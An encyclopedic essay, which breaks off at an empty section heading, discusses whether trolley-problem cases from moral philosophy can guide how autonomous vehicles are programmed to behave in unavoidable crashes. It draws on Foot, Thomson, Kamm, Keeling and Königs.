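# Whether trolley dilemmas can guide how autonomous vehicles are programmed for crashes

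## The trolley cases and the question of crash programming

The trolley problem is a puzzle in moral philosophy about when it is permissible to kill some people to save others. It is based on invented cases, many involving a runaway trolley (a tram), in which someone can save several people only by an act that kills fewer. Most people find the act permissible in some cases and wrong in others, although the numbers are the same. Since about 2014, philosophers, psychologists and engineers have brought these cases into a debate about how an autonomous vehicle should behave when it cannot avoid a collision and every available course will seriously hurt someone. Some think the cases help answer this question, while others think they are misleading because roads differ from tracks and a computer differs from a bystander at a switch.

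### The cases and the puzzle

The original trolley case, in the British philosopher Philippa Foot's *The Problem of Abortion and the Doctrine of the Double Effect* (1967), was about a crash. Foot started with a pilot who must decide whether to steer a falling aeroplane from a more to a less inhabited area, then replaced the pilot with the driver of a runaway tram. The driver cannot stop and can only choose between two narrow tracks. Five workmen are on one track and one is on the other, and anyone on the track the tram enters will die. Foot thought it clear that the driver should steer towards the one man. She compared the driver with a judge who can stop a mob from killing five hostages only by framing an innocent person and having him executed. She wrote that most of us would be appalled if the judge did this.

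In *The Trolley Problem* (1985), the philosopher Judith Jarvis Thomson set out the versions that are now standard. In Transplant, a surgeon has five patients who will die today without new organs. A healthy young man with the right blood type, in for a check-up, declines the surgeon's request to donate his, but the surgeon could still cut him up and save the five. In Bystander at the Switch, now usually called Switch, the trolley's driver has fainted, and a passer-by can throw a switch that diverts the trolley from five workmen onto a side track, where it will kill one. In Footbridge, which Thomson called Fat Man, there is no side track. You are standing on a bridge over the line next to a very heavy man who is leaning on the railing, and you could stop the trolley by shoving him into its path.

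Everyone Thomson asked said that the surgeon must not operate and that you must not push the man. She thought the bystander may turn the trolley. Hölzer (2025), in *Enter Technico*, cites a study in which about 90% of respondents thought it permissible to throw the switch and about 10% thought it acceptable to push the man.

In each case, acting kills one person and saves five. If only the number of deaths mattered, the surgeon should operate and the heavy man should be pushed over the railing. If killing one were always worse than letting five die, the bystander should leave the switch alone. Most people accept neither conclusion. So either something other than the number of deaths distinguishes the cases, or one of the judgments is mistaken, and philosophers still disagree about which after half a century. Lillehammer, in *The Trolley Problem*, a 2023 collection of essays, points out that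 the problem in its usual academic sense arises only from comparing two cases, not from a single tragic choice.

### Changing one feature at a time

Philosophers study the puzzle using the method of cases. They describe two situations that differ in only one respect, ask for a verdict on each, and use the answers to test a principle.

Foot distinguished negative duties not to injure people from positive duties to help them, and held that negative duties are in general stricter. The tram driver will kill someone on either track, so two negative duties conflict and he should do the lesser injury. The judge would have to injure one person in order to help others, and the driver's case does not justify that. Thomson then gave the choice to a bystander instead of the driver and kept the rest of the case the same. A bystander who does nothing injures no one, so if killing one is worse than letting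 five die, he must not touch the switch. Yet it seemed to Thomson that he may. If she was right, Foot's distinction cannot explain our judgments in all these cases.

Perhaps the surgeon does wrong because he uses the young man as a means, while the bystander uses nobody. Thomson tested this by supposing that the one person had vanished just before the agent acted. The bystander could still save the five, but the surgeon could not. In her loop variant, the side track circles back towards the five, and the trolley fails to reach them only because the body of a large workman on the loop stops it. Now the bystander needs the workman exactly as the surgeon needs the young man. She thought an extra stretch of track could not make a major moral difference, so using someone as a means does not explain the difference between the surgeon and the bystander either. She proposed instead that the bystander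 may act because he makes an existing threat fall on fewer people, without taking any step (such as shoving someone off a bridge) that would violate a person's rights even if it did him no harm. Frances Kamm, who has written extensively on these cases, has a different account.

Lin (2016), in *Why Ethics Matters for Autonomous Cars*, compares trolley cases to scientific experiments. Researchers have sent spiders into space to see how weak gravity affects their webs, and it is no objection that spiders do not live there. The comparison is a fair defence of using unrealistic cases, but it does less to show that people's judgments about them are reliable. Unlike the web a spider has spun, a judgment about a case can be revised. Thomson, as Lillehammer recounts, later changed her mind about the bystander and denied that he may turn the trolley.

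Foot also deliberately made the outcomes in her cases certain. She observed that in real life the man on the track might find a foothold on the side of the tunnel and survive. She set this aside because she wanted to know whether aiming at a death is morally different from merely foreseeing it, and different odds of death would have confounded the comparison.

### From sensors to a swerve

An autonomous vehicle repeatedly senses its surroundings and replans its path, unlike the bystander in the trolley case, who looks down the line once. Cameras, radar and often lidar (which measures distance with laser pulses) gather signals many times a second. Perception software turns these signals into a list of objects, such as a cyclist ahead or a parked van on the right, each with an estimated position and speed. Prediction software estimates where the moving objects may be over the next few seconds,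 often as several possible paths with a probability for each. The motion planner uses these predictions to choose the vehicle's own path and speed, and a controller converts that choice into steering, braking and acceleration.

Many motion planners use a cost function to give each possible path a number, then choose the path with the lowest number. Leaving the lane raises the number, passing close to a pedestrian raises it more, and a collision raises it a great deal. Someone has to set these weights, and Lin argues that science and engineering cannot reveal the right ones, because weighing hitting one thing against hitting another is already a value judgment.

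The planner can only work with what the earlier stages supply. Hölzer notes that sensors have more difficulty detecting small people, such as children, and that training data may contain too few examples of some groups. Current systems also cannot reliably recognise age, gender or social status, or always count the people in front of them, according to Hölzer. The first fatal crash of a Tesla on its "autopilot" setting, in 2016, involved a detection failure, not a choice between victims. The sensors did not properly distinguish a white truck from the bright sky, as Nyholm (2023) recalls in *Ethical Accident Algorithms for Autonomous Vehicles and the Trolley Problem*.

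The usual scale of driving automation comes from *Taxonomy and Definitions for Terms Related to Driving Automation Systems* (2021), published by SAE International, a standards body for vehicle engineers. It runs from Level 0, no automation, to Level 5, full automation. At Levels 1 and 2, the system does part of the driving and a human does the rest. From Level 3 upwards, the system does all the driving while engaged, and its function includes avoiding crashes or making them less severe. A Level 3 system still relies on a person who is ready to take over, a Level 4 system can bring the vehicle to a safe state by itself, and a Level 5 system would have no such person and would not be limited to particular conditions. Momentary emergency braking does not count as driving automation. SAE International discourages the word "autonomous", but writers on ethics still use it for a vehicle whose automated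 system does all the driving, at least within stated conditions.

Those conditions, which include the speeds, road types and weather that engineers built the system for, are the vehicle's operational design domain (ODD). A driverless taxi may be at Level 4 in the mapped districts of one city and be unable to drive itself anywhere else. Hölzer uses the name "ODD fallacy" for the assumption that a car that drives itself in one domain will manage equally well in others. This is often an unstated assumption in hypothetical cases about cars, where the cars can go everywhere and recognise everyone.

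Crash programming is whatever in a vehicle's design determines how it behaves when a collision is likely or unavoidable. Engineers may write it as a rule, such as braking as hard as possible and staying in the lane when no clear path remains. It may also result from training a neural network on recorded or simulated driving. The car's behavior in a crash then depends on the training examples and how engineers scored the results, possibly without any code specifically for crashes. Both kinds of vehicle have crash programming, even if their designers never considered who would get hit.

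### How trolleys came to the road

Nyholm points out that Kamm described an early version of this problem in a 1996 book, where she imagined a self-driving ambulance. Its makers must program it in advance either to rush dying patients to hospital even if it runs into pedestrians on the way, or never to do so. But Kamm was interested in moral theory, and no such ambulance was on sale at the time.

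Driverless trains provided the link between trolley cases and actual machines. In *Why Machine Ethics?*, Allen, Wallach and Smit (2006) noted that such trains already ran at airports and on some metro lines, and asked whether trolley cases might be "one of the first frontiers for machine ethics". They thought dilemmas like Foot's would become more likely as rail networks grew more complicated. Wendell Wallach and Colin Allen repeated the suggestion in their 2009 book *Moral Machines*. Judging by the quotation in the Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews review of the book, they found in the cases "the complexity of human responses to ethical questions". They did not propose to derive instructions for trains from them.

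The first publication applying ethical theories to the decisions of self-driving vehicles appeared in 2014, according to a literature review that Hölzer cites. Lin's chapter, first published in 2015, opens with a car that must swerve into either an eight-year-old girl or an 80-year-old grandmother. It later adapts the trolley problem to a manually driven car whose driver, through malice or inattention, is about to run over five pedestrians. The car's crash-avoidance system takes control and swerves in the only direction it can, killing one person. Lin also spent a year in a Stanford engineering laboratory and gave talks to Google, Tesla and others in the industry. According to Stanford CIS's *Would You Pull the Trolley Switch?*, the trolley problem was usually among the first examples he used to show that better engineering would not answer every question.

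The best-known version comes from *The social dilemma of autonomous vehicles* (Bonnefon, Shariff and Rahwan, 2016), which had circulated as a preprint since 2015. A car is heading for several pedestrians. If it stays on course it kills them, and if it swerves it kills one passer-by. In a harsher variant, swerving kills the car's own passenger. Both are standard vehicle dilemmas, cases in which every option open to an autonomous vehicle seriously harms someone. Bonnefon, Shariff and Rahwan put such cases to members of the public, and a much larger online survey, the Moral Machine, grew out of the project.

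Bonnefon and colleagues conceded that such situations seemed unlikely, but argued that programming must include decision rules for them even if they never arise. Whether that is true depends on what counts as a rule. If a car simply brakes in its lane, its design already determines what it will do in the dilemma, but that does not mean anyone has to write an instruction about one passer-by and several pedestrians.

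Applying trolley cases to autonomous vehicles also separated them from the contrasting cases philosophers had paired them with. Keeling (2019), in *Why Trolley Problems Matter for the Ethics of Automated Vehicles*, defines a trolley case as any situation in which the vehicle must take one of two actions with known outcomes, and thereby distributes benefits and burdens among people whose interests it cannot all satisfy. Switch fits this definition, but so do many other situations, and the definition does not require a second case such as Footbridge. The interviewee in Pacific Standard's *Is the Trolley Problem Derailing the Ethics of Self-Driving Cars?* conceded that the contrast had been lost. Foot's comparison of the driver and the judge had challenged the idea that only the number of lives matters, whereas the vehicle studies "just presented all the cases that make sense for utilitarianism",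 the theory that the right act is the one with the best overall results.

The footbridge case can be adapted to autonomous vehicles. Norbert Paulo and Lando Kirchmair, whose 2025 book is the subject of Hölzer's article, imagine an empty self-driving car whose brakes have failed. It will hit five pedestrians unless someone redirects a tiny autonomous car, with one passenger inside, into its path. Paulo and Kirchmair judge that a car may swerve to reduce the harm but that nobody may sacrifice the microcar's passenger. These judgments match the usual ones about the original trolley cases, that one may divert the trolley but may not push a person into its path.

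### What might transfer

"Can trolley cases guide crash programming?" is really several questions, because different things might transfer from the invented cases to decisions about vehicle dilemmas.

If a bystander may turn a trolley from five people onto one, one might infer that a car may swerve from five onto one. This inference holds only if the two situations are alike in every morally relevant respect, and even Lin's careful adaptation of the trolley case adds a new morally relevant feature. When the car's system takes control from a human driver who is about to hit five people, the manufacturer may become responsible for killing the one, though it might have had no responsibility for the five.

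A principle that explains our verdicts in trolley cases might apply to vehicles even where the verdicts themselves do not. Keeling admits that trolley cases are no use as a programming tool. He uses them to argue against the claim that avoiding harm is all that should matter in a vehicle's design, since that claim would imply that the surgeon in Transplant ought to operate. If the best explanation of our verdicts is that killing is worse than letting die, designers have some reason to respect that difference, although other considerations, such as who caused the danger, may outweigh it on the road. But people agree much more about the verdicts than about what explains them, so engineers have no agreed principle to apply.

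The lesson might instead be about method. An engineer who wonders whether it matters that a victim is inside the car could hold the speed, the number of people and the chance of death fixed, change only where the victim sits, and see whether the judgment changes. This doesn't rely on any verdict about trolleys. Nyholm goes further, holding that comparing trolleys and cars is almost bound to be useful, if only indirectly, because working out where the comparison fails helps clarify what matters in real crashes. That is probably true, but it is a weak claim, since a comparison with ambulances or lifeboats might help in the same way.

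## Frances Kamm on what the trolley problem is for

Frances Kamm has probably examined trolley cases in more detail than anyone else, and she is one of the few contributors to that literature who have also written about self-driving cars. Her view of how the cases can help car designers depends on her understanding of the trolley problem, which differs from that of most writers on cars. She set out that understanding at length in *Who Turned the Trolley?* (Kamm 2013), the first of two Tanner Lectures she gave at Berkeley and later published as *The Trolley Problem Mysteries*. She does not discuss autonomous vehicles in either lecture.

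### What the cases have to explain

Kamm is a nonconsequentialist. She thinks that consequences matter but that it is not always right to do whatever produces the most good. Nonconsequentialists commonly believe in a side constraint against harming innocent people who threaten nobody. As Kamm uses the term, a side constraint limits how we may pursue the greater good, and no number of lives saved can outweigh it. Transplant suggests that there is such a constraint, but Switch makes it unclear exactly what the constraint forbids.

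For Kamm, the trolley problem is the question of why we may kill people in some ways but not in others when the killing saves a larger number, even if the alternative is only to let that number die. The same question comes up without trolleys, such as when someone can divert a flood or an unmanned missile from a city towards a country town. It also comes up when the stakes are serious injuries instead of deaths.

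Lawlor (2022), in *The Ethics of Automated Vehicles*, also takes the problem to be one of explaining verdicts that seem to conflict. Lawlor asks, for example, how we could hold that a car should not swerve while accepting that we should divert the trolley in a case that looks much the same. Others use "trolley problem" more loosely. Woollard, in *The New Trolley Problem*, applies it to any use of idealised cases to find out which features matter morally. The looser usage is fine as long as readers know which one is meant. The case of a car that must hit either one pedestrian or five can be a trolley problem in Woollard's sense, but taken alone it is not one in Kamm's.

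### Who turns the trolley

Kamm compares herself to a detective with a body on the track, who wants to know who did it and how. The question of who did it goes back to Foot's view that the driver may turn the tram because he will kill somebody either way. Thomson's bystander seemed to be a counterexample, because he would kill nobody by doing nothing and yet seemed permitted to turn the trolley. In 2008, Thomson decided that he may not turn it.

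Thomson made that argument with the example of a driver who suddenly sees five people on the street ahead and whose brakes fail. He can carry on and kill the five, steer right and kill one person, or steer left and kill himself. If he takes his hands off the wheel and runs the five down, he cannot plausibly say that he only let them die, whereas a bystander who stands still kills nobody. Thomson thought that a driver with these options has a duty to kill himself.

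Thomson also imagined a third track with the bystander himself on it. He has no duty to turn the trolley on himself, since that would be heroism. But if he would not sacrifice his own life, Thomson asked, how can he decently sacrifice someone else's? Kamm answers that imposing a harm on someone is different from demanding that he volunteer for it. She thinks you may put a shield around the five, knowing that the trolley will bounce off it towards one other person, even if you would not do so if it would bounce towards you instead.

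Kamm has two further cases against the view that what a person may do depends only on whether he would otherwise be a killer. In the first, the driver is still at the controls and can stop the trolley only by pressing a button that tips a heavy man off a bridge into its path. This driver will otherwise kill five people, so on Foot's account he may press the button. Kamm thinks he may not, just as a bystander may not. She uses a button so that nobody can attribute the verdict to the shock of pushing a man by hand. In the second case, the driver has been thrown from the trolley and has landed beside a switch. If he does nothing now, he lets five people die, although he will also have killed them because he started the trolley. Kamm thinks he may throw the switch.

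If these verdicts are right, a driver who would otherwise kill the five may not use every means of saving them, and a bystander may turn the trolley too. Kamm suggests that being the driver affects duty instead, so the driver may be obliged to turn the trolley where a bystander is only permitted to. For vehicles, this would mean that whether the maker, the owner or the passenger counts as the driver matters more to who must act than to which manoeuvres are permissible.

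### How the trolley is turned

Kamm's proposed answer to the "how" question is a Principle of Permissible Harm. It covers serious harm to innocent people who threaten no one, where the harm accompanies the saving of others. Kamm describes this version as rough:

- The act is permissible if the lesser harm results, even directly, from the greater good itself, from a component of that good, or from a means that has one of these as its "noncausal flip side".
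- The act is impermissible if a mere means to the greater good directly causes the lesser harm, or if the agent brings about the harm as a mere means to the good.

The phrase "noncausal flip side" is easiest to understand from Switch, where the greater good is that five people go on living. Because nothing else threatens them, the trolley's moving away from them is their being safe, rather than a cause of it. Kamm concedes, in response to comments by the philosopher Derek Parfit, that this is strictly true only of the first instant of safety. But that instant is part of the longer life that makes saving them worthwhile.

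In Switch, the bystander throws the switch and the trolley moves away from the five, which is already part of the good. The same departing trolley then hits the man on the side track. His death therefore results from something that already includes part of the good, so the bystander may act.

In Footbridge the order is different. You shove the man, he falls, and the trolley hits him. The five are safe only after the collision stops the trolley. His death comes before the good and is part of what produces it, and you may not push him. Transplant works the same way. The surgeon kills the young man and puts his organs into five patients. Killing him does not itself remove any threat to them, and they recover only later, once they have his organs.

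The doctrine of double effect would sort these three cases equally well. It holds that a harm can be permissible as a foreseen side effect even where the same harm would be wrong if intended as a means. Kamm rejects this explanation partly because of another of Foot's cases, in which a doctor can save five patients with a gas that will also kill one person who cannot be moved. The doctor does not intend this death, yet Foot and Kamm both think he may not use the gas. On Kamm's principle, he may not use it because it is a mere means to the cure and kills directly. She also thinks a driver may turn his trolley from the five even if he does so only because the man on the other track is his enemy. A principle about causal structure has the advantage that it can be applied to machines without first deciding what a motion planner intends.

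Other cases show how the principle differs from Thomson's earlier suggestion that the bystander may act because he makes an existing threat fall on fewer people. In one, the five are sitting on a giant turntable and you can swing them out of the trolley's path, but their weight in the new position will send rocks down on someone else. Kamm thinks you may turn the table even though the rocks never threatened the five, because the five people's safety itself leads to the harm. But she thinks you may not send in a second trolley to knock the first off course if the second will crush somebody on its way.

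She also has an answer to Thomson's loop, in which the workman's body has to stop the trolley. Turning the trolley frees the five from the original threat but creates a new one, and the collision with the workman keeps that new threat from reaching them. So her principle may allow turning the trolley, but not giving it an extra push just to make sure it hits him.

Kamm's principle is not hard to apply to vehicles if everyone involved is innocent and the outcomes are known. A car that steers away from five pedestrians has the structure of Switch, whether it hits one other pedestrian or hits a wall and kills its own passenger. Paulo and Kirchmair's microcar case has the structure of Footbridge, and Kamm's principle implies the same verdict they reached.

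Kamm herself thinks the principle needs repair, because it forbids too much in some cases and permits too much in others. Suppose a trolley and a tractor both threaten five people. Turning the trolley will kill one person, but on its new course it will also press a switch that stops the tractor. Turning it seems permissible, but the principle forbids it, because the five are still about to die under the tractor when the trolley turns away, so their survival is not the flip side of its turning. In another case, a bystander can turn a trolley away from eight people, either towards one person or towards his own life-support machine, which is keeping five others alive and which he has no duty to provide. The principle permits him to turn it towards the one. Kamm thinks he should turn it towards the machine, because the five have no complaint against his withdrawing optional help, whereas the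 one has a complaint against being killed.

Even if a principle fits all our judgments about cases, Kamm says, we still have to see whether it reflects some concept or value that matters morally. She suggests that permissible ways of harming substitute one person for others as the victim of a danger, while impermissible ways subordinate that person to the others, either by using him for their benefit or by treating direct harm to him as less important than the use of some means that helps them. If she is right, the principle reflects the standing people have in relation to one another, and not only our verdicts about trolleys.

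In her second lecture, Kamm also concludes that the full principle, which weighs a greater good against a lesser harm, governs only impartial agents. She thinks a person in danger has a "personal prerogative" to favour his own life. A man standing on the track in front of five others may duck, for example, even though the trolley will then kill them. He may also hold up a shield that deflects a trolley towards five people, but he may not topple five people into its path. She leaves open whether he may push the trolley away towards the five. A friend or bodyguard might be permitted to act on his behalf. The full principle therefore can't settle whether an autonomous vehicle should act as its passenger's bodyguard or as an impartial bystander. We would have to decide that before we knew whether the principle applied.

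### An ambulance programmed in advance

In her early work, Kamm came closest to discussing crash programming in her 1996 book *Morality, Mortality*, where she described a self-driving ambulance. According to Nyholm, she asked whether anything could ever justify programming the ambulance to reach hospital fast even if it hits pedestrians.

One possible justification is that more people would survive overall. Another is that everyone in the town might have agreed to the programming in advance, when it improved everybody's chances and nobody knew who would be the patient in the back and who would be the pedestrian in front.

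On the view Kamm defends in the Tanner Lectures, saving more people overall would not justify the ambulance driving on and killing the pedestrian. The patients are dying of their injuries or illnesses, and the ambulance is no threat to them. Its journey is only a means to their recovery, and it kills the pedestrian directly, as the doctor's gas does. If a larger number of survivors could justify killing the pedestrian, the surgeon in Transplant could use the same argument. In *What, if any, harm can a self-driving car do?*, Woollard discusses a version with one passenger and one pedestrian and also concludes that the car should stop.

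Prior agreement is harder to assess. Kamm's lectures come closest to discussing it in a remark about military conscription. If we all established a draft, she says, each of us would have to accept the risk of being called up, although none of us would have to volunteer. So people can owe it to one another to run a risk without owing anyone an act of heroism, and a town that voted for the fast ambulance might say this about its pedestrians. But Kamm adds that perhaps only a government may draft people, and that a conscript ordinarily may not resist, while a man on the side track may resist even by sending the trolley back. Anyone who defends the ambulance by appealing to agreement would have to explain why the pedestrian is more like the conscript than the man on the side track. It would be strange if a vote took away the pedestrian's permission to jump out of the way, or to stop the ambulance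 if he could.

### Use and abuse

Kamm joined the debate about real vehicles in 2020 with a chapter called "The Use and Abuse of the Trolley Problem". According to Nyholm, part of her argument is about fault. In trolley cases, no one is more to blame than anyone else for being in danger, but we cannot assume this in traffic. One person may have run out against a red light while another is waiting on the pavement, and Kamm thinks that some people may therefore be more liable to harm than others. The philosopher Antti Kauppinen makes nearly the same point. Kamm formulated her principle for innocent people who threaten no one, so designers cannot use it to decide how a vehicle should treat someone whose recklessness created the danger.

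Kamm's other complaint, in Nyholm's account, is that many vehicle dilemmas do not have the structure of the trolley problem. Philosophers built the trolley cases to find out what a bystander should consider when several equally innocent people are in immediate danger and he can save some only by killing others. Most of the pictures in the Moral Machine survey, for example, are not about this question.

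Kamm keeps the people alike in every morally relevant respect and changes how one of them comes to die. A typical Moral Machine picture, in which a car must kill either three grandfathers or four toddlers, changes who dies and keeps the way of killing nearly the same. Answers to a question like this can't confirm or refute a principle about ways of killing, and we can't use such a principle to decide whether a toddler's life should count for more than a grandfather's. As Nyholm notes, the comparison may therefore teach us nothing about cars, and nothing about the trolley problem either.

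In her 2022 book *Rights and Their Limits*, which also covers medical treatment and redistributive economic policy, Kamm nevertheless considers the possibility that the trolley problem can help determine which rights are involved in programming self-driving cars, according to the abstract on Harvard Kennedy School's page for the book. This is a more modest use than looking up a verdict, since it involves asking what claims a pedestrian or a passenger has against being harmed in a particular way, and then whether a proposed program respects them. The overview on Uehiro Oxford Institute's page for the book also stresses that distinctions should not be ignored when constructing hypothetical cases. By that standard, a pair of vehicle cases that differ only in the way of harming would be a fair test, while a set of pictures in which fault, age and numbers all change together would be a poor one,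 at least for this purpose.

Even the modest use runs into a difficulty when both sides have computers. Kamm argued in the lectures that the victim of a permissible harm may resist it, and *Rights and Their Limits* proposes the same, according to Harvard University's page on the book. This is reasonable for two people and a trolley. But suppose one car may swerve towards a second, and the second may force it back towards the people it was avoiding. A company that programs both cars, or a regulator that sets rules for them, needs a common rule. It can hardly tell each car to push the collision back onto the other, and knowing what each party may do does not settle which rule to adopt.

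### Can such fine judgments be trusted?

Kamm says openly that whenever she has a principle that fits our judgments, she looks for new cases where it fails. She told her audience that the many cases in the lecture "will not be enough". A very admiring review of her earlier book *Intricate Ethics* in Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews calls the book "extraordinarily dense".

The main objection is that a principle built this way may describe only Kamm's own reactions. She thinks, for instance, that the doctor may not use a gas that will poison a bystander, but that he may use a harmless gas that changes the air currents and so carries deadly germs to the bystander. Not everyone will feel sure of this. Kamm and the later Thomson disagree even about the simple case of the bystander at the switch. Some philosophers argue on more general grounds that judgments about such cases are unreliable. Allen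 Wood, whom Nyholm quotes, thinks that in many of them it is "simply indeterminate what the agent should do", and that the real moral issue is how anyone allowed the situation to arise. Wood cites the novelist Dorothy Allison, who refused to say whether a single lifeboat should go to five people or to one, and wanted to know instead why there weren't more lifeboats.

Kamm replies directly to the demand for more lifeboats. Like Lin, she compares invented cases to experiments, and she adds that they must be cases where rival theories imply different answers. Making sure that people always have other options in real life would not help us find out which theory is correct. This is a good defense of moral theory, but it is less satisfying to a safety engineer, who mainly wants fewer people to die and for whom better brakes are the equivalent of more lifeboats.

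Her reply to the worry about mere reactions has to come from her account of method. People may be unable to state the principles behind their judgments, so someone who cannot explain a verdict may still have a good reason for it. More importantly, she holds that a principle must not only match people's verdicts but also reflect something that matters in its own right. Voorhoeve (2009) subtitled *Frances Kamm*, his interview with her, "In Search of the Deep Structure of Morality", which is a fair description of her aim.

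That is the right test, but her principle only partly passes it. Subordination explains Footbridge well, because there you use a man as a brake, but it explains the gas case less well, because the doctor does not use the bystander for anything. Kamm has to say that the doctor treats harm to the bystander as less important than the use of the gas, and someone could say something similar about the man on the side track in Switch. She says that substituting one victim for others is permissible when it happens "in certain ways", but we have to go back to the cases to find out which ways.

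Some of her judgments therefore deserve more confidence than others. Most people agree that we may not push the man off the bridge, and the proposed reason, that pushing him subordinates him to the five, would apply equally to the passenger in the microcar. Her verdicts about air currents and tractors have much less support, and an engineer would be unwise to rely on them.

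## How a hypothetical case could bear on a real one

Suppose we are certain that nobody may push the heavy man off the bridge. That judgment is about a trolley case, and nothing follows from it about a car unless we add further premises. People who apply trolley cases to autonomous vehicles often leave these premises unstated, as do some of their critics. Once we state the premises, we can distinguish three arguments, and an objection that defeats one may not weaken another.

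### Arguing by analogy

One argument carries over a verdict. Königs (2022), in *Of Trolleys and Self-Driving Cars*, gives it in roughly this form:

1. It is wrong to kill one person to save several in trolley case T.
2. Vehicle dilemma S does not differ from T in any morally relevant way.
3. So it is wrong to kill one person to save several in S.

If we replace "wrong" with "permissible", the same argument would lead from Switch to the conclusion that a car may swerve. The argument is valid, so whether it succeeds depends on premise 2. Anyone who relies on that premise has to show that no difference between the cases matters, while an opponent can refute it by finding one that does.

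Nyholm and Smids (2016), in *The Ethics of Accident-Algorithms for Self-Driving Cars*, examined the comparison that Lin, Bonnefon and others had drawn between trolley cases and autonomous-car crashes, and found several differences. In their example, a heavy truck leaves its lane and heads for an autonomous car with five passengers. The car can save them only by swerving onto the pavement, where it will hit an elderly pedestrian. At first glance, this looks much like the trolley case Switch.

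Nyholm and Smids argue that programming an autonomous car for a crash differs from the bystander's decision in a trolley case in three respects. Many people with different interests must decide together in advance, and they may consider anything relevant. These people cannot ignore who is morally and legally responsible. They also do not know what will happen, since a truck driver may brake or a pedestrian may jump clear. A human driver who must choose in an instant between hitting one person and hitting five is closer to the bystander than the programmers are. Nyholm and Smids accept that trolley cases can be useful in moral theory, but they call the literature on them "not the best, nor perhaps even a particularly good" place to look for help with cars.

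Königs combined their differences with others from the literature into a list of eight:

| | Trolley case | Vehicle dilemma |
|---|---|---|
| Time to decide | A split second | Long in advance |
| Who decides | One person | Many people, such as ethicists, politicians and lawyers |
| What they may consider | A few stipulated facts | Anything relevant, including the context |
| Responsibility | Left out | Central |
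| Outcomes | Certain | Risky or uncertain |
| Other people's behaviour | Makes no difference | Partly determines the result |
| Repetition | The choice comes up once | The choice comes up repeatedly |
| Position of the agent | A bystander in no danger | A car that can do harm and suffer it |

Some of these differences weaken the analogy more than others. Thomson's bystander has only moments to act, but philosophers have discussed his problem for decades without changing it, and a committee could do the same. The time available and the number of people deciding matter mainly because a policy chosen in advance covers many crashes. Nyholm and Smids mention that minimising the expected number of deaths may be easier to justify for a policy than as a standard for judging a driver in an emergency. Risk is a more direct problem. Someone who would never let a car do something certain to kill a pedestrian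 might accept a 1% chance of killing him to save five passengers.

Not every relevant difference weakens the analogy, though. If we may not push an innocent man in front of a trolley to save five innocent people, pushing him can hardly become permissible because the five caused the danger themselves. So premise 2 is stronger than necessary, and the argument needs only that S not differ from T in any way that counts against the verdict. A few more arguments succeed with this weaker premise, but only where we know which way each difference counts. We often don't know that when the differences involve uncertainty or other people's reactions.

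Lawlor gives an example of a verdict that fails to carry over. Seven adults are waiting to cross a road. One runs, having judged correctly that she can get clear of the approaching car's lane. Five others follow her too slowly and end up in front of the car, and the seventh stays on the pavement. The car cannot stop in time. It can brake and hit the five, swerve one way and hit the first runner, or swerve the other way and hit the person on the pavement. Lawlor compares this with a three-track version of Switch, where the trolley will kill five people unless someone diverts it left or right, and there is one person on each side track. Anyone who would turn the trolley in Switch has no obvious reason to avoid either side track in this version. Yet most people would find it especially hard to accept the car driving onto the pavement. The numbers are the same in both cases, but only the road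 case includes a place where pedestrians are entitled to be safe.

Königs concludes that direct analogies are almost never available, "apart maybe from very few exceptions". Paulo (2023), in *The Trolley Problem in the Ethics of Autonomous Vehicles*, is more hopeful, arguing that direct analogies with Switch and Footbridge can inform judgments about certain vehicle dilemmas. Königs, who had read a manuscript of Paulo's on the subject, describes their disagreement as mostly a matter of degree, since Paulo agrees that such analogies work only in rare situations. Paulo and Kirchmair's imagined case, in which a microcar's one passenger could die to stop a runaway car, may be one of these situations. But it resembles Footbridge so closely because Paulo and Kirchmair stipulated who would die on each course, which nobody could do in a real crash.

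### Carrying over a principle

Someone who gives up on the analogy can still hope that trolley cases reveal a principle, and that the principle applies on the road along with whatever else matters there. The argument might go like this:

1. The best explanation of our verdicts in trolley cases is that some factor, such as whether the agent kills or merely lets die, matters morally.
2. The factor is present in some of the things an autonomous vehicle can do.
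3. A factor that matters in simple cases also matters in complicated ones, unless we have a reason to think otherwise.
4. So designers have some reason to take the factor into account.

Keeling argues that a trolley case can bear on a vehicle dilemma without resembling it as a whole. The argument starts from a simple picture of morality in which acts have many properties, and some of these, such as causing gratuitous harm, affect whether an act is permissible. A trolley case isolates one property by leaving out nearly all the others, so that we can see what difference it makes.

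Keeling compares trolley cases with the ideal gas law, which relates the pressure, volume, amount and temperature of a gas. The law is true only of an ideal gas, whose particles have no size and lose no energy when they collide. No such gas exists, but the law still describes quite accurately how many real gases behave. So the objection that cars will never meet a trolley case needs a further premise, that a kind of case is relevant only if cars will meet it. By the same reasoning, the ideal gas law would be irrelevant to real gases such as air.

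Keeling's example is closer to real driving than Transplant is. A motorcyclist is skidding towards a crowd of pedestrians. If an autonomous vehicle brakes, the motorcycle will hit and kill the pedestrians. If it accelerates into the motorcyclist, it will kill him but deflect the skid, and the pedestrians will be unharmed. Keeling thinks it is permissible for the vehicle to brake. If only harm mattered, the vehicle would have to ram the motorcyclist. So something else seems to matter, and the obvious candidate is the difference between doing harm and allowing it.

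Keeling uses this case against de Freitas, Anthony and Alvarez, who wrote that the main safety goal for any driver is to avoid harm. He reads them as holding that harm is the only property that affects whether an action is permissible, which is a much stronger claim. A single convincing counterexample is still enough to refute anyone who holds that stronger view.

Trolley cases leave out features of real crashes, such as who caused the danger and a manufacturer's special duties to its passengers. Keeling agrees that trolley cases can't provide the whole answer for this reason. But he says that if letting someone die is morally relevant, it remains relevant even when other things are too. And people who claim that only harm matters cannot defend themselves by listing further considerations, because they would be conceding that other things matter.

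A more serious version of the objection is that reasoning about risk is different in kind from reasoning about known outcomes, as Nyholm and Smids maintain. Keeling replies with the standard formula for the expected utility of an action *a*:

EU(*a*) = Σ cr(ω) × u(*x*)

Here ω is one way the world might be, such as the pedestrian stepping into the road, and cr(ω) is the probability the vehicle assigns to it. The outcome of the action in that situation is *x*, and u(*x*) is its moral value. We multiply the two numbers for each situation and add up the results to get the action's expected value. Keeling argues that trolley cases help us determine u. They might show that an outcome in which the car kills someone is worse than one in which it lets someone die, and we need to know this before the expected value is meaningful. This is a good reply if risk matters morally only through the probabilities.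 It is less obvious how the reply would help someone who thinks that exposing a person to danger can wrong him even if he comes to no harm.

Keeling also thinks that trolley cases contribute to a criterion of rightness, which is what makes an act right, and not to a decision procedure, which is a way of deliberating. He borrows this distinction from utilitarian ethics. A utilitarian may believe that right acts are those with the best results and still advise people to be kind and grateful instead of calculating. Some philosophers have proposed algorithms that take a crash as input and return the permissible actions. Derek Leben's, for example, compares everyone's chances of survival under each action and picks the action whose worst-off person has the best chance. Keeling thinks that cars could not follow such instructions, partly because they won't know the chances, but that philosophers,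 engineers and others can use the criterion when they discuss the moral implications of technical choices.

### Does a factor keep its weight?

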